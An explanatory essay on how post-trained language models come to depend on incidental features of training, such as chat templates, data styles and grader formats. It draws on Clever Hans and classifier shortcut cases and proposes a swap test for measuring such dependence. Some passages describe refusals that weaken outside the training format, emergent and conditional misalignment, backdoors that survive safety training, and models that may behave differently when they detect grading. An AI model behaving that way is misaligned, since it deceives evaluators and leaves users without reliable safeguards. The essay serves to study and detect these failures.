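# Incidental features of the supervision setup that trained models learn to depend on

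## How a trained model comes to depend on the way it was supervised

Language models learn to act as assistants in a fairly uniform training environment, and some of what they learn can come to depend on incidental features of that environment. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from Anthropic, answers the question "Is 5+8=13?" by saying no and then giving 13 as the correct answer. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes this and many other failures to cues that models pick up in training. The same mechanism can affect more important behaviour. A model may refuse dangerous requests in the format its developer used but comply in another, or work well with one set of software tools and badly with an equivalent set.

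### Post-training and the supervision setup

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, or into an agent that uses software tools over many steps. This stage usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people or other models write example responses to prompts and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make those responses more probable. Reinforcement learning (RL) often follows. The model produces its own responses, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Tülu 3, an open model from the institute Ai2, went through SFT on about 940,000 examples, then training on comparisons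 between responses, and then RL on problems with checkable answers. Its developers released all of the training data, so researchers can trace the model's learned behaviors to their origins.

The supervision setup is everything a developer uses to train and judge a model. The developer chooses only some of the setup's properties deliberately. An incidental feature is a property that the developer did not intend the model's behaviour to depend on.

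Every part of the setup has such features. A chat model reads a conversation as one long string, in which a chat template of fixed text and special tokens marks who is speaking. The model needs the template to tell speakers apart, but nobody intends a refusal to depend on it. The system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer or operator places before the conversation, may open with the same sentence in every training example. Agents also have a harness, the software and instructions around the model, where the incidental feature might be the name of a file-editing tool or the order of its arguments.

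Incidental features that come from data sources are harder to notice, because developers assemble post-training data from many collections, each with its own style. Murray and colleagues found the word "elucidate" about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, with 85% of the uses in a single set of coding exercises. The trained model sometimes answered formally worded requests with code the user had not asked for.

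The grader may be a person, a reward model (a network that predicts human ratings), a language model acting as judge, or a program. A grading program must first find the answer in the text, and some programs look for it inside a box drawn with LaTeX, a typesetting language used for mathematics. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question that the base model Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly in a plain sentence. After RL training, the model put the same answer in a box. A program that looks only for the box would report an improvement on that question, even though both answers were correct.

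### Why the data cannot separate a task from a constant feature

Suppose that a feature T, such as the chat template, appears in every training example. The rules "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests when T is present" then give the same output on every example, so they have the same training loss. More data of the same kind will not separate them, and neither will a held-out test set from the same source, because T is present there too. Training determines how the model responds to a request when T is present, but does not directly constrain how it responds when T is absent. Its response without T depends on what the model did before post-training and on which of the many adequate solutions the architecture and training algorithm favour.

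Researchers described the general problem before chat models existed. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The paper showed such predictors behaving very differently in deployment, with examples from medical imaging, clinical risk prediction and genomics, among other fields. Post-training makes the problem worse in one respect. An image classifier usually has a well-defined right feature to learn, such as the shape of an animal, but post-training data, as Murray and colleagues point out, show that a behaviour should occur and rarely specify exactly when. For example, a set of sample refusals doesn't define every request the model should refuse.

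In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) argue that the task coincides with an incidental quality shared by every example because the intention of whoever assembled the data determines both. Their main example comes from Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on code with hidden vulnerabilities, of the kind a malicious programmer might write. The models became hostile or harmful on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. When Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but framed it as educational material, the broad misconduct did not appear.

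Gilligan-Lee and colleagues offer an explanation for why a model so readily absorbs a property shared by its training examples. They treat each example's push on the weights as a sum of two parts, one from the shared property and one from the task. The shared property pushes in nearly the same direction every time, so its contributions add up. A complex task such as writing insecure code pushes in many directions, because it covers database injection, buffer overflows, hard-coded passwords and so on. The strongest single direction in the total weight change should therefore approximate the shared property. The division into two parts is an assumption, but an experiment supports it. The researchers fine-tuned a coding model with 32 billion parameters on insecure code, found the strongest direction of change in each part of the model they had trained, and repeated the fine-tuning with updates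 along those directions blocked. The misalignment disappeared, and the model kept 98% of its task performance. In a much smaller model trained on bad medical advice, the same procedure reduced misalignment about fivefold.

In that case, the training responses shared a property, and the model reproduced it on prompts of every kind. When the training prompts share a property, the model may instead fail to apply what it learned to prompts without that property.

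### A toy model with four weights

A small logistic model makes the risk concrete. Let H be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a benign one, and let T be 1 when the chat template is present. The model computes

logit of refusal = b₀ + b₁T + b₂H + b₃(H × T)

where a logit z corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The four weights belong to the intercept, the template, harmfulness, and harmfulness in the presence of the template.

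In training, T is always 1, so the template column in the data is identical to the intercept column, and the harmful-with-template column is identical to the harmful column. The data therefore determine only the sums b₀ + b₁ and b₂ + b₃, not how each sum is divided between its two coefficients. If the fitted logits are +4 for harmful requests and −4 for benign ones (refusal rates of 98.2% and 1.8%), then b₀ + b₁ must be −4 and b₂ + b₃ must be 8.

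Most training methods have some tendency to keep weights small. Suppose this takes the usual form of a penalty on squared weights, equal for all four. Splitting −4 into −2 and −2 gives a penalty of 4 + 4 = 8, while −4 and 0 gives 16, so each weight takes half. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proved the corresponding result for regression with squared error: under any strictly convex penalty, identical columns receive identical coefficients. Without the template, only b₀ and b₂ still act, the logits halve to +2 and −2, and the refusal rates become 88.1% and 11.9%. Because refusals of harmful requests fall from 98.2% to 88.1%, the share of these requests that the model answers rises more than sixfold, from 1.8% to 11.9%.

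Zou and Hastie also showed that the equal split is one of many solutions under the lasso, which penalizes the absolute values of the coefficients. Any division of the coefficients' sum between two identical columns does equally well, as long as the parts do not differ in sign. All the rows below fit the training data equally well and have the same lasso penalty.

| Division of the weights | b₀ | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ | Harmful refused, no template | Benign refused, no template |
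|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | −2 | −2 | 4 | 4 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| Nothing depends on the template | −4 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| Only the reaction to harm depends on it | −4 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Everything depends on it | 0 | −4 | 0 | 8 | 50% | 50% |

An evaluation that always includes the template would give these four models identical scores. One of them has no safeguard at all without it.

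The toy model leaves out a good deal, including the fact that a real model's weights do not start at zero. Gradient descent changes the weights of two identical columns by the same amount, so without a penalty, any initial difference between those weights survives training. Pre-training therefore helps determine the final weights.

Real networks also don't treat equally predictive features equally. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the right label, from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it from the input. The experiments used artificial data with two features and varied both properties. Linear models showed relatively little bias toward the more available feature. Networks with even one nonlinear hidden layer preferred it when the two features were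 equally predictive, and if it was available enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a stronger bias. A chat template puts the same tokens in the same places every time, so it should be highly available, and a real model might depend on it more heavily than the toy model does. That is an extrapolation, because these experiments used classifiers and features that varied from example to example, whereas a template that never varies predicts nothing by itself and can only act as a condition on something else.

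### Features that accompany the task part of the time

Many incidental features are present in some training examples and absent from others, and a model learns these because they help it predict. Hermann and colleagues note that when a shortcut correlates with the intended feature, even a statistically optimal classifier will rely on the shortcut to some extent. This reliance becomes a problem when the correlation no longer holds in use.

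In one of Tülu 3's mathematics training sets, about 23% of prompts contain LaTeX, against 0.07% in the other mathematics sets, and 65% of responses call a Python package for symbolic algebra. Tülu 3 has no access to that package when it answers users. When Murray and colleagues inserted LaTeX into ordinary mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model's calls to the package rose by 50%, often with invented output, and its accuracy fell. Grammar can have a similar effect. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) found that models come to associate a subject area with the sentence structures common in that subject's training examples, and that this association can sometimes override a prompt's meaning.

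A partial correlation at least leaves some evidence in the data. Once a few training examples lack the template, the toy model's columns are no longer identical, and the data begin to determine all four weights.

### The same problem under reinforcement learning

RL can also produce this dependence, even though it rewards results rather than training the model to copy a fixed text. RL maximises average reward over the contexts that occur in training, so behaviour in any other context has no effect on that average. If T is present in every training context, a policy that behaves well only when T is present gets the same average reward as one that behaves well everywhere.

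*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a version of the problem in which an agent pursues a proxy, an objective that coincides with the intended one during training. According to the paper, which objective the agent learns depends mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm, and a proxy has an advantage if it is easier to learn or offers more frequent reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) sorts the levels of a game-like environment into distinguishing levels, where the proxy and the intended goal conflict, and non-distinguishing levels, where they agree. In two of its three environments, every training method it tried produced high returns on the non-distinguishing levels, whatever mix of levels the agents had trained on. Those returns are no evidence about performance on the distinguishing levels,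 where agents that failed at the intended goal often remained competent enough to pursue the proxy.

Language models seem to carry their existing biases towards certain features into RL. In earlier work on ordinary fine-tuning, Lovering and colleagues found two predictors of a feature's influence: how easily the model can extract it after pre-training, and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contain. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found the same tendency in RL. RL also does not reliably remove cues learned during SFT. Murray and colleagues measured several of Tülu 3's cues at each post-training stage and found that later stages strengthened some and weakened others, in no pattern they could predict, and generally did not eliminate them. The cues appeared in all three sizes of the model, from 8 billion to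 405 billion parameters.

### What can happen when the setup changes

Dependence on a feature of the training data can make a skill disappear. Tülu 3's training data include exercises in extracting facts from a passage, which have a distinctive layout and one-word answers. When Murray and colleagues put 1,500 logical reasoning questions in that layout, without asking for short answers, the model used 70% fewer tokens on average, often skipped its working, and lost 14% in accuracy. Qwen2-7B, which had different post-training, hardly changed. This kind of loss is usually the easiest to notice, because users complain about wrong answers.

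If a safeguard weakens, the person who receives the harmful answer may have no reason to report it. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic researchers trained models on prompts similar to those in one of their misconduct evaluations. Misconduct on that evaluation fell, but results on separate automated audits did not improve. The researchers regard such training as risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

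Finally, a particular context can trigger a bad habit. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a model gave no misaligned answers under standard evaluation but many under a system prompt about coding. Evaluators will see such a habit only if they happen to test in the right context. Those who look only for falling scores will miss it, and will probably miss weakened safeguards too.

### Ordinary sensitivity and planted backdoors

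Language models respond to wording in general, so a change in behaviour after a change of prompt does not prove that post-training created the dependence. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) searched for prompts deliberately unrelated to the task, and on several combinations of model and benchmark these matched or beat its comparison prompts. The effects were highly specific to the model, benchmark and prompt.

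Models learn to depend on some cues before post-training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that fixing only the first two tokens of a base model's response could bring its performance close to that of its RL-trained counterpart. The researchers then retrained Olmo-3-7B from an intermediate checkpoint on edited data. They could make an arbitrary token trigger reasoning by substituting it for an existing cue in the data, and could remove a cue's effect by changing its associations. If an assistant reasons well only after a certain opening phrase, its base model may already have done the same.

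The natural test is to compare the base model with the post-trained model, each with and without the feature. *As a Language Model* (2026) does this by switching the chat template on and off in both kinds of model, to separate the effects of the weights from those of the format. This comparison works less well for behaviour that the base model barely shows. Retraining gives stronger evidence where it is practical. For example, Tülu 3 tends to end its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with a phrase expressing hope that the answer is correct. Murray and colleagues found the phrase in 93% of the matching training examples, and when they removed it from the SFT data, the retrained models never produced it.

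Extra context can also hide a dependence. The same researchers found far fewer failures in Claude models when they added Anthropic's published system prompts. In Tülu 3, earlier conversation turns suppressed a habit of rejecting true statements, even when those turns showed the habit. The researchers suggest that any added text makes the prompt less like the bare prompts in which the model learned the cue. If so, testing with bare prompts may overstate how often users of a finished product will encounter the problem, while testing inside the product may miss failures that return when someone else builds on the model directly.

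A backdoor is a cue that someone plants on purpose, such as a rare phrase that makes a model write unsafe code. Models may well learn backdoors and accidental cues through the same mechanism, and backdoor experiments are informative about whether learned cues persist through later training. *As a Language Model* cites work by Hubinger and colleagues in which hidden triggers survived safety training. These experiments are a poorer guide to how common accidental cues are or what they look like, because an attacker knows what the trigger does and picks one that ordinary users will not type. Accidental cues can appear in ordinary requests and often make a behaviour more likely without fully determining it, and nobody has a list of them.

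## Clever Hans and the classifiers that learned the wrong cue

The standard example of an accidental cue comes from animal psychology. In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, was exhibiting a horse named Hans that appeared to do arithmetic, read, name musical notes and work out dates, mostly by tapping out numbers with a hoof. Hans was responding to slight movements that people made unknowingly, as the psychologist Oskar Pfungst explained in *Clever Hans* (1911), the English translation of his 1907 German book. Reliance on such a cue is still called the Clever Hans effect, in machines as well as in animals.

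### A commission that found no trick

Many people suspected fraud, but von Osten charged no admission, and Hans also answered strangers when his owner was away. In September 1904 thirteen men, among them a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, met to decide whether anyone was deliberately signalling to the horse. One man watched von Osten's head, another his eyes and another his right hand, while the circus manager watched his overall behaviour. Nobody saw a signal, and the group's report ruled out both tricks and unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar". It recommended a scientific investigation.

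The commission had even tried some questions whose answers the questioner did not know. In five tests, one man gave Hans a number and left, and von Osten then came in and asked the horse to do a calculation with it. Hans nearly always tapped the original number instead of the result. Pfungst later suggested that Hans was responding to an onlooker who still had that number in mind. If so, the control failed because it kept the answer from the questioner but not from the onlookers in the courtyard.

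### Pfungst's controls

Stumpf's own investigation ran from 13 October to 29 November 1904, with Pfungst conducting the experiments. Pfungst first tested Hans on questions whose answers nobody present knew. When he held up number cards that only the horse could see, Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 tests, compared with 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number. For addition, two people each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans heard both. He got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when Pfungst repeated the problems with the answers known.

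Even Hans's few successes needed checking. He tended to tap 3 whatever the question, so a correct answer of 3 meant little. He answered four of 14 questions about dates correctly, but his keeper was standing nearby and knew the answers. When Pfungst chose more remote dates, Hans no longer answered correctly.

Hans therefore needed something from the people around him. Von Osten believed that the horse could hear a question even when the questioner only thought it. Pfungst found that Hans answered just as well when nobody asked the question, even silently, so the help had to come while he was tapping. Pfungst then fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans got 89% of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 6% of 35 when he could not. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort could not explain the failures.

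Hans struggled to see round the blinders, and in 11 further tests Pfungst could not tell whether he had succeeded. Pfungst counted these separately. Counting them as tests in which Hans could not see the questioner could have been misleading, as an earlier round with smaller blinders shows. In that round, Hans was right in 24% of the tests in which he could not see the questioner, 82% of those in which he could, and 72% of 39 doubtful ones. Von Osten counted the doubtful tests as unseen, which raises the unseen score to about 53% and makes vision seem unnecessary. Anyone who removes a cue only partly can make the same mistake.

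Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, the questioner bent slightly forward to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked slightly upward, and Hans stopped. Some people objected that the questioner might be reacting to the horse, so Pfungst measured which moved first. Two observers started stopwatches on an agreed tap, and one stopped the watch when the head moved, the other when the hoof began its return. The interval averaged 0.45 seconds over 127 measurements, which Pfungst reduced to about 0.3 to allow for error in the method. The head clearly moved first when the questioner was Pfungst or Carl Georg Schillings, an explorer who often exhibited Hans. The timings for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest, were much less consistent, and in one early series the hoof moved first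 every time.

Pfungst's decisive test was to produce the cue on purpose. He lowered his head without asking anything, and Hans began tapping in 29 of 30 tests. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and did not move until 14, Hans tapped 14. He ran 26 tests of this kind, with similar results. Pfungst could also reproduce Hans's habit of tapping faster when the answer was a large number, which admirers had taken for intelligence because Hans seemed to know he had a long way to go. The speed depended on how far the questioner leaned forward, and von Osten leaned further when he expected a large number.

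Finally, Pfungst played the horse's role himself. He asked 25 people to concentrate on a number while he tapped with his hand and watched for a signal to stop. All but two made the same kind of involuntary movement, usually less than a millimetre, and almost none of them noticed it.

### How von Osten taught the cue without knowing it

Von Osten spent about four years trying to teach Hans arithmetic with wooden pins, a counting frame and number charts, rewarding right answers with bread and carrots. Pfungst reconstructed what probably happened. Von Osten leaned forward to watch the hoof and, without noticing, straightened up at the correct tap. If Hans happened to stop then, he got a carrot. The pins, the balls on the frame and the spoken words kept changing, but the movement was the same every time, so the reward meant for counting taught Hans to stop at the movement. As Hans improved, von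 Osten became less tense and the movement shrank, until even experienced observers could no longer see it.

Von Osten's teaching method also kept him from finding out. He insisted on a fixed order of lessons and fixed wording, so questioners had to say "2 and 2", never "2 plus 2". Pfungst pointed out that if von Osten had skipped ahead, or asked for the logarithm of 1000, he would have discovered that nothing was too difficult for Hans. A correct answer on material Hans had never studied would have revealed much more than another correct sum.

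Von Osten noticed some of the evidence. He knew that if he asked for 7 and stood up at 5, Hans stopped at 5. He demonstrated this to Pfungst's group five times but put it down to the horse's caprice. Hans was also often wrong by exactly one, which looked like miscounting but happened because the questioner had moved slightly too early or too late.

### Cues that came from the people who made the labels

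Machine-learning researchers call a rule like Hans's a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real-world use. The closest precedent for a model depending on its supervision setup is a shortcut that annotators created while producing labelled examples.

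In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67% of SNLI's test examples correctly, even though the task should be impossible without the premise. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, the classifier scored about 53%, compared with 35% for always choosing the most common label.

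The clues came from the workers' habits. To contradict a sentence quickly, workers added "nobody" or "not", or said that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. To write a sentence that must be true, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or removed a number. To write one that might be true, they added a purpose or a cause, which made these hypotheses longer. The instructions probably encouraged some of this, much as von Osten unintentionally cued his horse. Their example, about two dogs running through a field, gave "There are animals outdoors" as the implied sentence, and "animal" and "outdoors" both became strong signs of that label.

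If a classifier succeeds on hypotheses alone, the data contain a shortcut, but other models might not use it. To check, Gururangan and colleagues scored three of the best inference models of the time separately on the examples the simple classifier got right and those it got wrong. The strongest model scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, but 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The other two showed similar gaps. The second group may also be harder for other reasons, so the shortcut may not explain the whole gap. The wording in that group tends to point to the wrong label, so a score of 72.7% also suggests that the models had learned something about inference.

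Such a cue is hard to remove from finished data because no single example is wrong. If a developer deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains under the other two labels and becomes a cue for them. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the cues across labels instead.

### Images that reveal where they came from

Combining data from several sources can also introduce cues. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The rate of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at Indiana University. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

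A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Much of the higher figure required no medical skill, since ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each hospital separately, so that knowing the hospital could not help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

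The network could easily have identified the hospital from the image. A second network, trained to do this, was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own. Even within Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency department images from ward images without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored one department's images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they checked the images by hand.

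To show that the unequal pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
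| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became more informative, the internal score rose and the external score fell. A developer who chose a model by its internal score would have picked the worst one for Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the internal gains clearly did not carry over. Labelling may also have contributed to the original difference between the hospitals, because the program that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted a case as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the others used.

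In the X-rays, traces of the hospital were spread across the whole image. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a cue small enough to cut out. The study examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs, using a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to a decision. Both classifiers were accurate on horses. One of them, an older type of model, relied mainly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened this classifier's "horse" response, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

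The other classifier, a deep neural network, hardly reacted when the tag was removed, but it used image padding to recognise aeroplanes. The network accepted only square images, so the developers' software padded the borders of the rest, and the padding around aeroplanes was usually plain blue, like the sky. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. Because this cue came from the training software rather than the photographs, it is the closest of the image cases to a chat template. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed it when they inspected the pixel maps by eye, and found it only after a program grouped the maps by similarity.

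### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its reward by reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in a random accessible place, the agent often missed it and ran to the end of the level. It was still good at getting through levels, but it had apparently learned to move right rather than collect coins.

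The agent's success rate alone would understate the failure, because the coin often lies on the way to the wall. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication that trained an agent on 100,000 levels, reports that the agent got the coin 59.13% of the time. An agent that chose at random between three rightward movements got it 55.50% of the time, and the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. The original paper made a similar comparison by adding an invisible coin that an agent could hit only by accident. Its agents got the visible coin somewhat more often than the invisible one, so they were not completely indifferent to it.

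The coin's position never varied in training, whereas the source tag appeared in only some of the horse pictures. Another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that a small amount of variation was enough to correct the behaviour. An agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level learned to collect them anywhere.

### The method these cases share

All these investigators kept the task the same and changed the learner's access to a suspected cue. They removed the cue to see whether performance depended on it and, where they could, presented it alone to see whether it was enough to produce the behaviour. Pfungst did both with Hans, and Lapuschkin and colleagues did both with the source tag.

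Each step covers a weakness in the other. Removing a cue can harm performance simply because the altered input is strange, as blinders might upset a horse. That explanation becomes much less plausible if the cue alone then produces the behaviour, even where the behaviour is wrong. But a cue can be sufficient in principle without a particular model relying on it, so the hypothesis-only classifier needed the follow-up with full inference models.

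Some cues cannot be removed from the input. A hypothesis always has wording, and almost every part of an X-ray carries traces of its hospital. Investigators can instead break the link between the cue and the correct answer. Gururangan and colleagues selected test examples where the cue pointed to the wrong answer, and Zech and colleagues equalised pneumonia rates across hospitals in the training data. Moving the coin away from the wall had the same purpose.

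### Where the comparison with language models fails

Hans could not count and got the answer from the questioner's head movement. The wording of a hypothesis and the identity of a hospital also carry information about the answer, so a model can use them in place of the intended skill. A constant chat template carries no such information, so it cannot replace a skill. A model that refuses harmful requests only when the template is present may still recognise the harm without it but fail to act. Hans's failure behind blinders showed that he lacked the skill, whereas a language model that fails in a new format may have the skill but need the original format to use it. CoinRun is closer to the language model's case, since the agent could still navigate when the coin moved.

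Language models also respond to many cues at once. Hans depended on sight, which blinders could block. A language model receives the task and its incidental features in the same stream of text, and removing the usual template only puts the prompt in another format, perhaps one the model has rarely seen. Tülu 3, for example, responded separately to LaTeX, formal vocabulary and the layout of a passage. If an evaluator removes one cue and sees no change, the model may still depend on the others.

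Pfungst concluded that Hans had associated certain movements with food, and found no evidence that the horse understood what von Osten wanted. Some language models, by contrast, reason explicitly about what a grader will reward. Such a model could change its behaviour when it sees a sign of grading that never appeared in its training data, so searching that data for suspicious correlations would not reveal the sign.

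## Designing a test for dependence on the training context

The swap test applies Pfungst's method to language models by changing one feature of the context, keeping the task the same, and comparing the model's behaviour. Changing a prompt is easier than showing that the resulting difference is real and that training caused it.

### The procedure

The evaluator starts by stating the behaviour precisely enough that two people would score the same response alike. For example, the evaluator might write "The response refuses the request and contains no instructions for carrying it out" rather than "The model is safe", which is too vague.

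The next step is to list the features that were constant in training, or that often accompanied the behaviour. A developer can find most of them in the training configuration and data, while an outsider has to rely on documentation and guesswork. Automated search, covered in a later section, can find features that nobody thought to list.

The evaluator then builds variants that each change one feature. Removing a feature also shortens the prompt, so it helps to test replacing it as well. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) controlled for length by adding spaces until every prompt had the same number of characters.

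Changing one feature at a time can miss features that substitute for each other. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made pairs of superficial changes to multiple-choice questions for the model Qwen3-8B, and some pairs reduced accuracy far more than either change alone. A variant that changes every listed feature at once is therefore worth adding. If the behaviour weakens in that variant, the evaluator can restore the features one by one to find which ones matter.

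Finally, the model answers the same prompts in every context, with the same sampling settings and preferably several responses per prompt. The scorer should not know which context a response came from.

### The dependence gap

Let c₀ be the training context and c₁ to c_K the variants. For each context c, let R(c) be the rate of the behaviour, averaged over all prompts. The dependence gap is the rate in the training context minus the average rate in the variants:

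G = R(c₀) − [R(c₁) + … + R(c_K)] / K

Two more numbers belong beside it. For a behaviour that should persist, such as refusing dangerous requests, the worst variant is the one with the lowest rate:

W = the smallest of R(c₁), …, R(c_K)

The share of variants that keep the behaviour depends on a tolerance δ, which the evaluator sets in advance:

S = (number of variants with R(c_k) ≥ R(c₀) − δ) / K

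Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests in the training context and 97%, 98%, 96%, 97% and 42% in five variants. The gap between the training rate and the variants' average is 12 points, which a mild weakening in every variant could also produce. But four of the five variants (80%) are within δ = 3 points of the training rate and the worst is at 42%, so one change disables most of the safeguard. When the test measures misconduct, the worst variant is the one with the highest rate, and a negative gap means that the misconduct is more common outside the training context.

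Using the same prompts in every context makes the gap more precise. Imagine 200 prompts with one response each in the training context and in a single variant. The model refuses 110 in both contexts, 22 only in the training context, 2 only in the variant, and 66 in neither. The refusal rates are 66% and 56%, so the gap is 10 points. With b = 22 and c = 2 for the prompts on which the contexts disagree, and N = 200, the standard error is

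√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N = √(24 − 2) / 200 ≈ 2.3 points

This gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 15 points. Treating the responses as two unrelated groups would give a standard error of 4.9 points and an interval from almost zero to nearly 20.

If the test collects several responses per prompt, the evaluator should calculate one difference between the two contexts for each prompt and base the standard error on those differences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends question-level differences for comparing two models, and the same reasoning applies to comparing two contexts. Treating repeated responses to one prompt as independent makes the result look too certain. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, the correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as the naive ones.

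### Controls that link the gap to training

To rule out a dependence that the model already had, the before-and-after control runs the same swap on the checkpoint from just before the training in question:

learned gap = G(after) − G(before)

*As a Language Model* measured how often eight open models added disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" when asked about themselves. With plain-text prompts, the base models did so in 12% of responses and the post-trained models in 36%, so post-training added 24 points with the format held constant. Using the chat template with the same post-trained weights raised the rate another 17 points, to 53%. The study did not run the base models with the template, so some of those 17 points could reflect a reaction to the template that the base models already had.

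This control reveals little about a base model that refuses only 5% of harmful requests in the training context, because its gap cannot exceed 5 points, however much the model depends on the format. In that case, it can help to test a sibling model, one of similar size and ability that learned the behaviour from other data. Qwen2-7B served as the sibling when Murray and colleagues put logic questions into the layout of Tülu 3's training exercises, and only Tülu 3 lost much accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would be a closer sibling for the smallest Tülu 3, because both were post-trained from the same base model.

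Comparing sibling models also shows whether the new context is simply harder. *AcuityBench* (2026) presented 527 medical cases both as exam-style questions and as conversations, and asked models how urgent each case was. Claude Opus 4.7 was 12.6 points more accurate on the exam-style questions, GPT-5.4 was equally accurate in both formats, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was 7 points more accurate in conversation. If the conversations were simply harder, all three models should have been less accurate on them.

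The test also needs checking. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and includes cases with a known effect, which the method should detect. For a swap test, the evaluator can do the same by running the training context twice and adding a model with a planted dependence.

The reverse swap puts the training feature into a prompt where the behaviour does not belong. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples are questions about when someone invented something they did not invent, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the sample answers correctly reject the premise. When Murray and colleagues asked about real inventions in the same form, the model sometimes denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod, so the form of the question was enough to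 produce a false denial.

A single failure could be a fluke, so Murray and colleagues retested failures that their automated search had found in several companies' models. They reworded each prompt in 20 ways and sampled 100 responses to each version. In most of these experiments, the models still failed in tens of percent of responses, only slightly less often than with the original wording.

### Differences that the test itself creates

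Some variants change the task. For example, a model whose new system prompt says it works for a poison-control centre may be right to answer a question about toxic doses that it would otherwise refuse. Romanou and colleagues accepted a variant only if the correct answer stayed the same and the prompt still contained everything needed to find it. A language model checked samples of every kind of change, and three experts also checked the riskiest kinds. They judged that 99.8% of the cases kept all crucial information. Safety prompts also need a check that refusal is still the right response.

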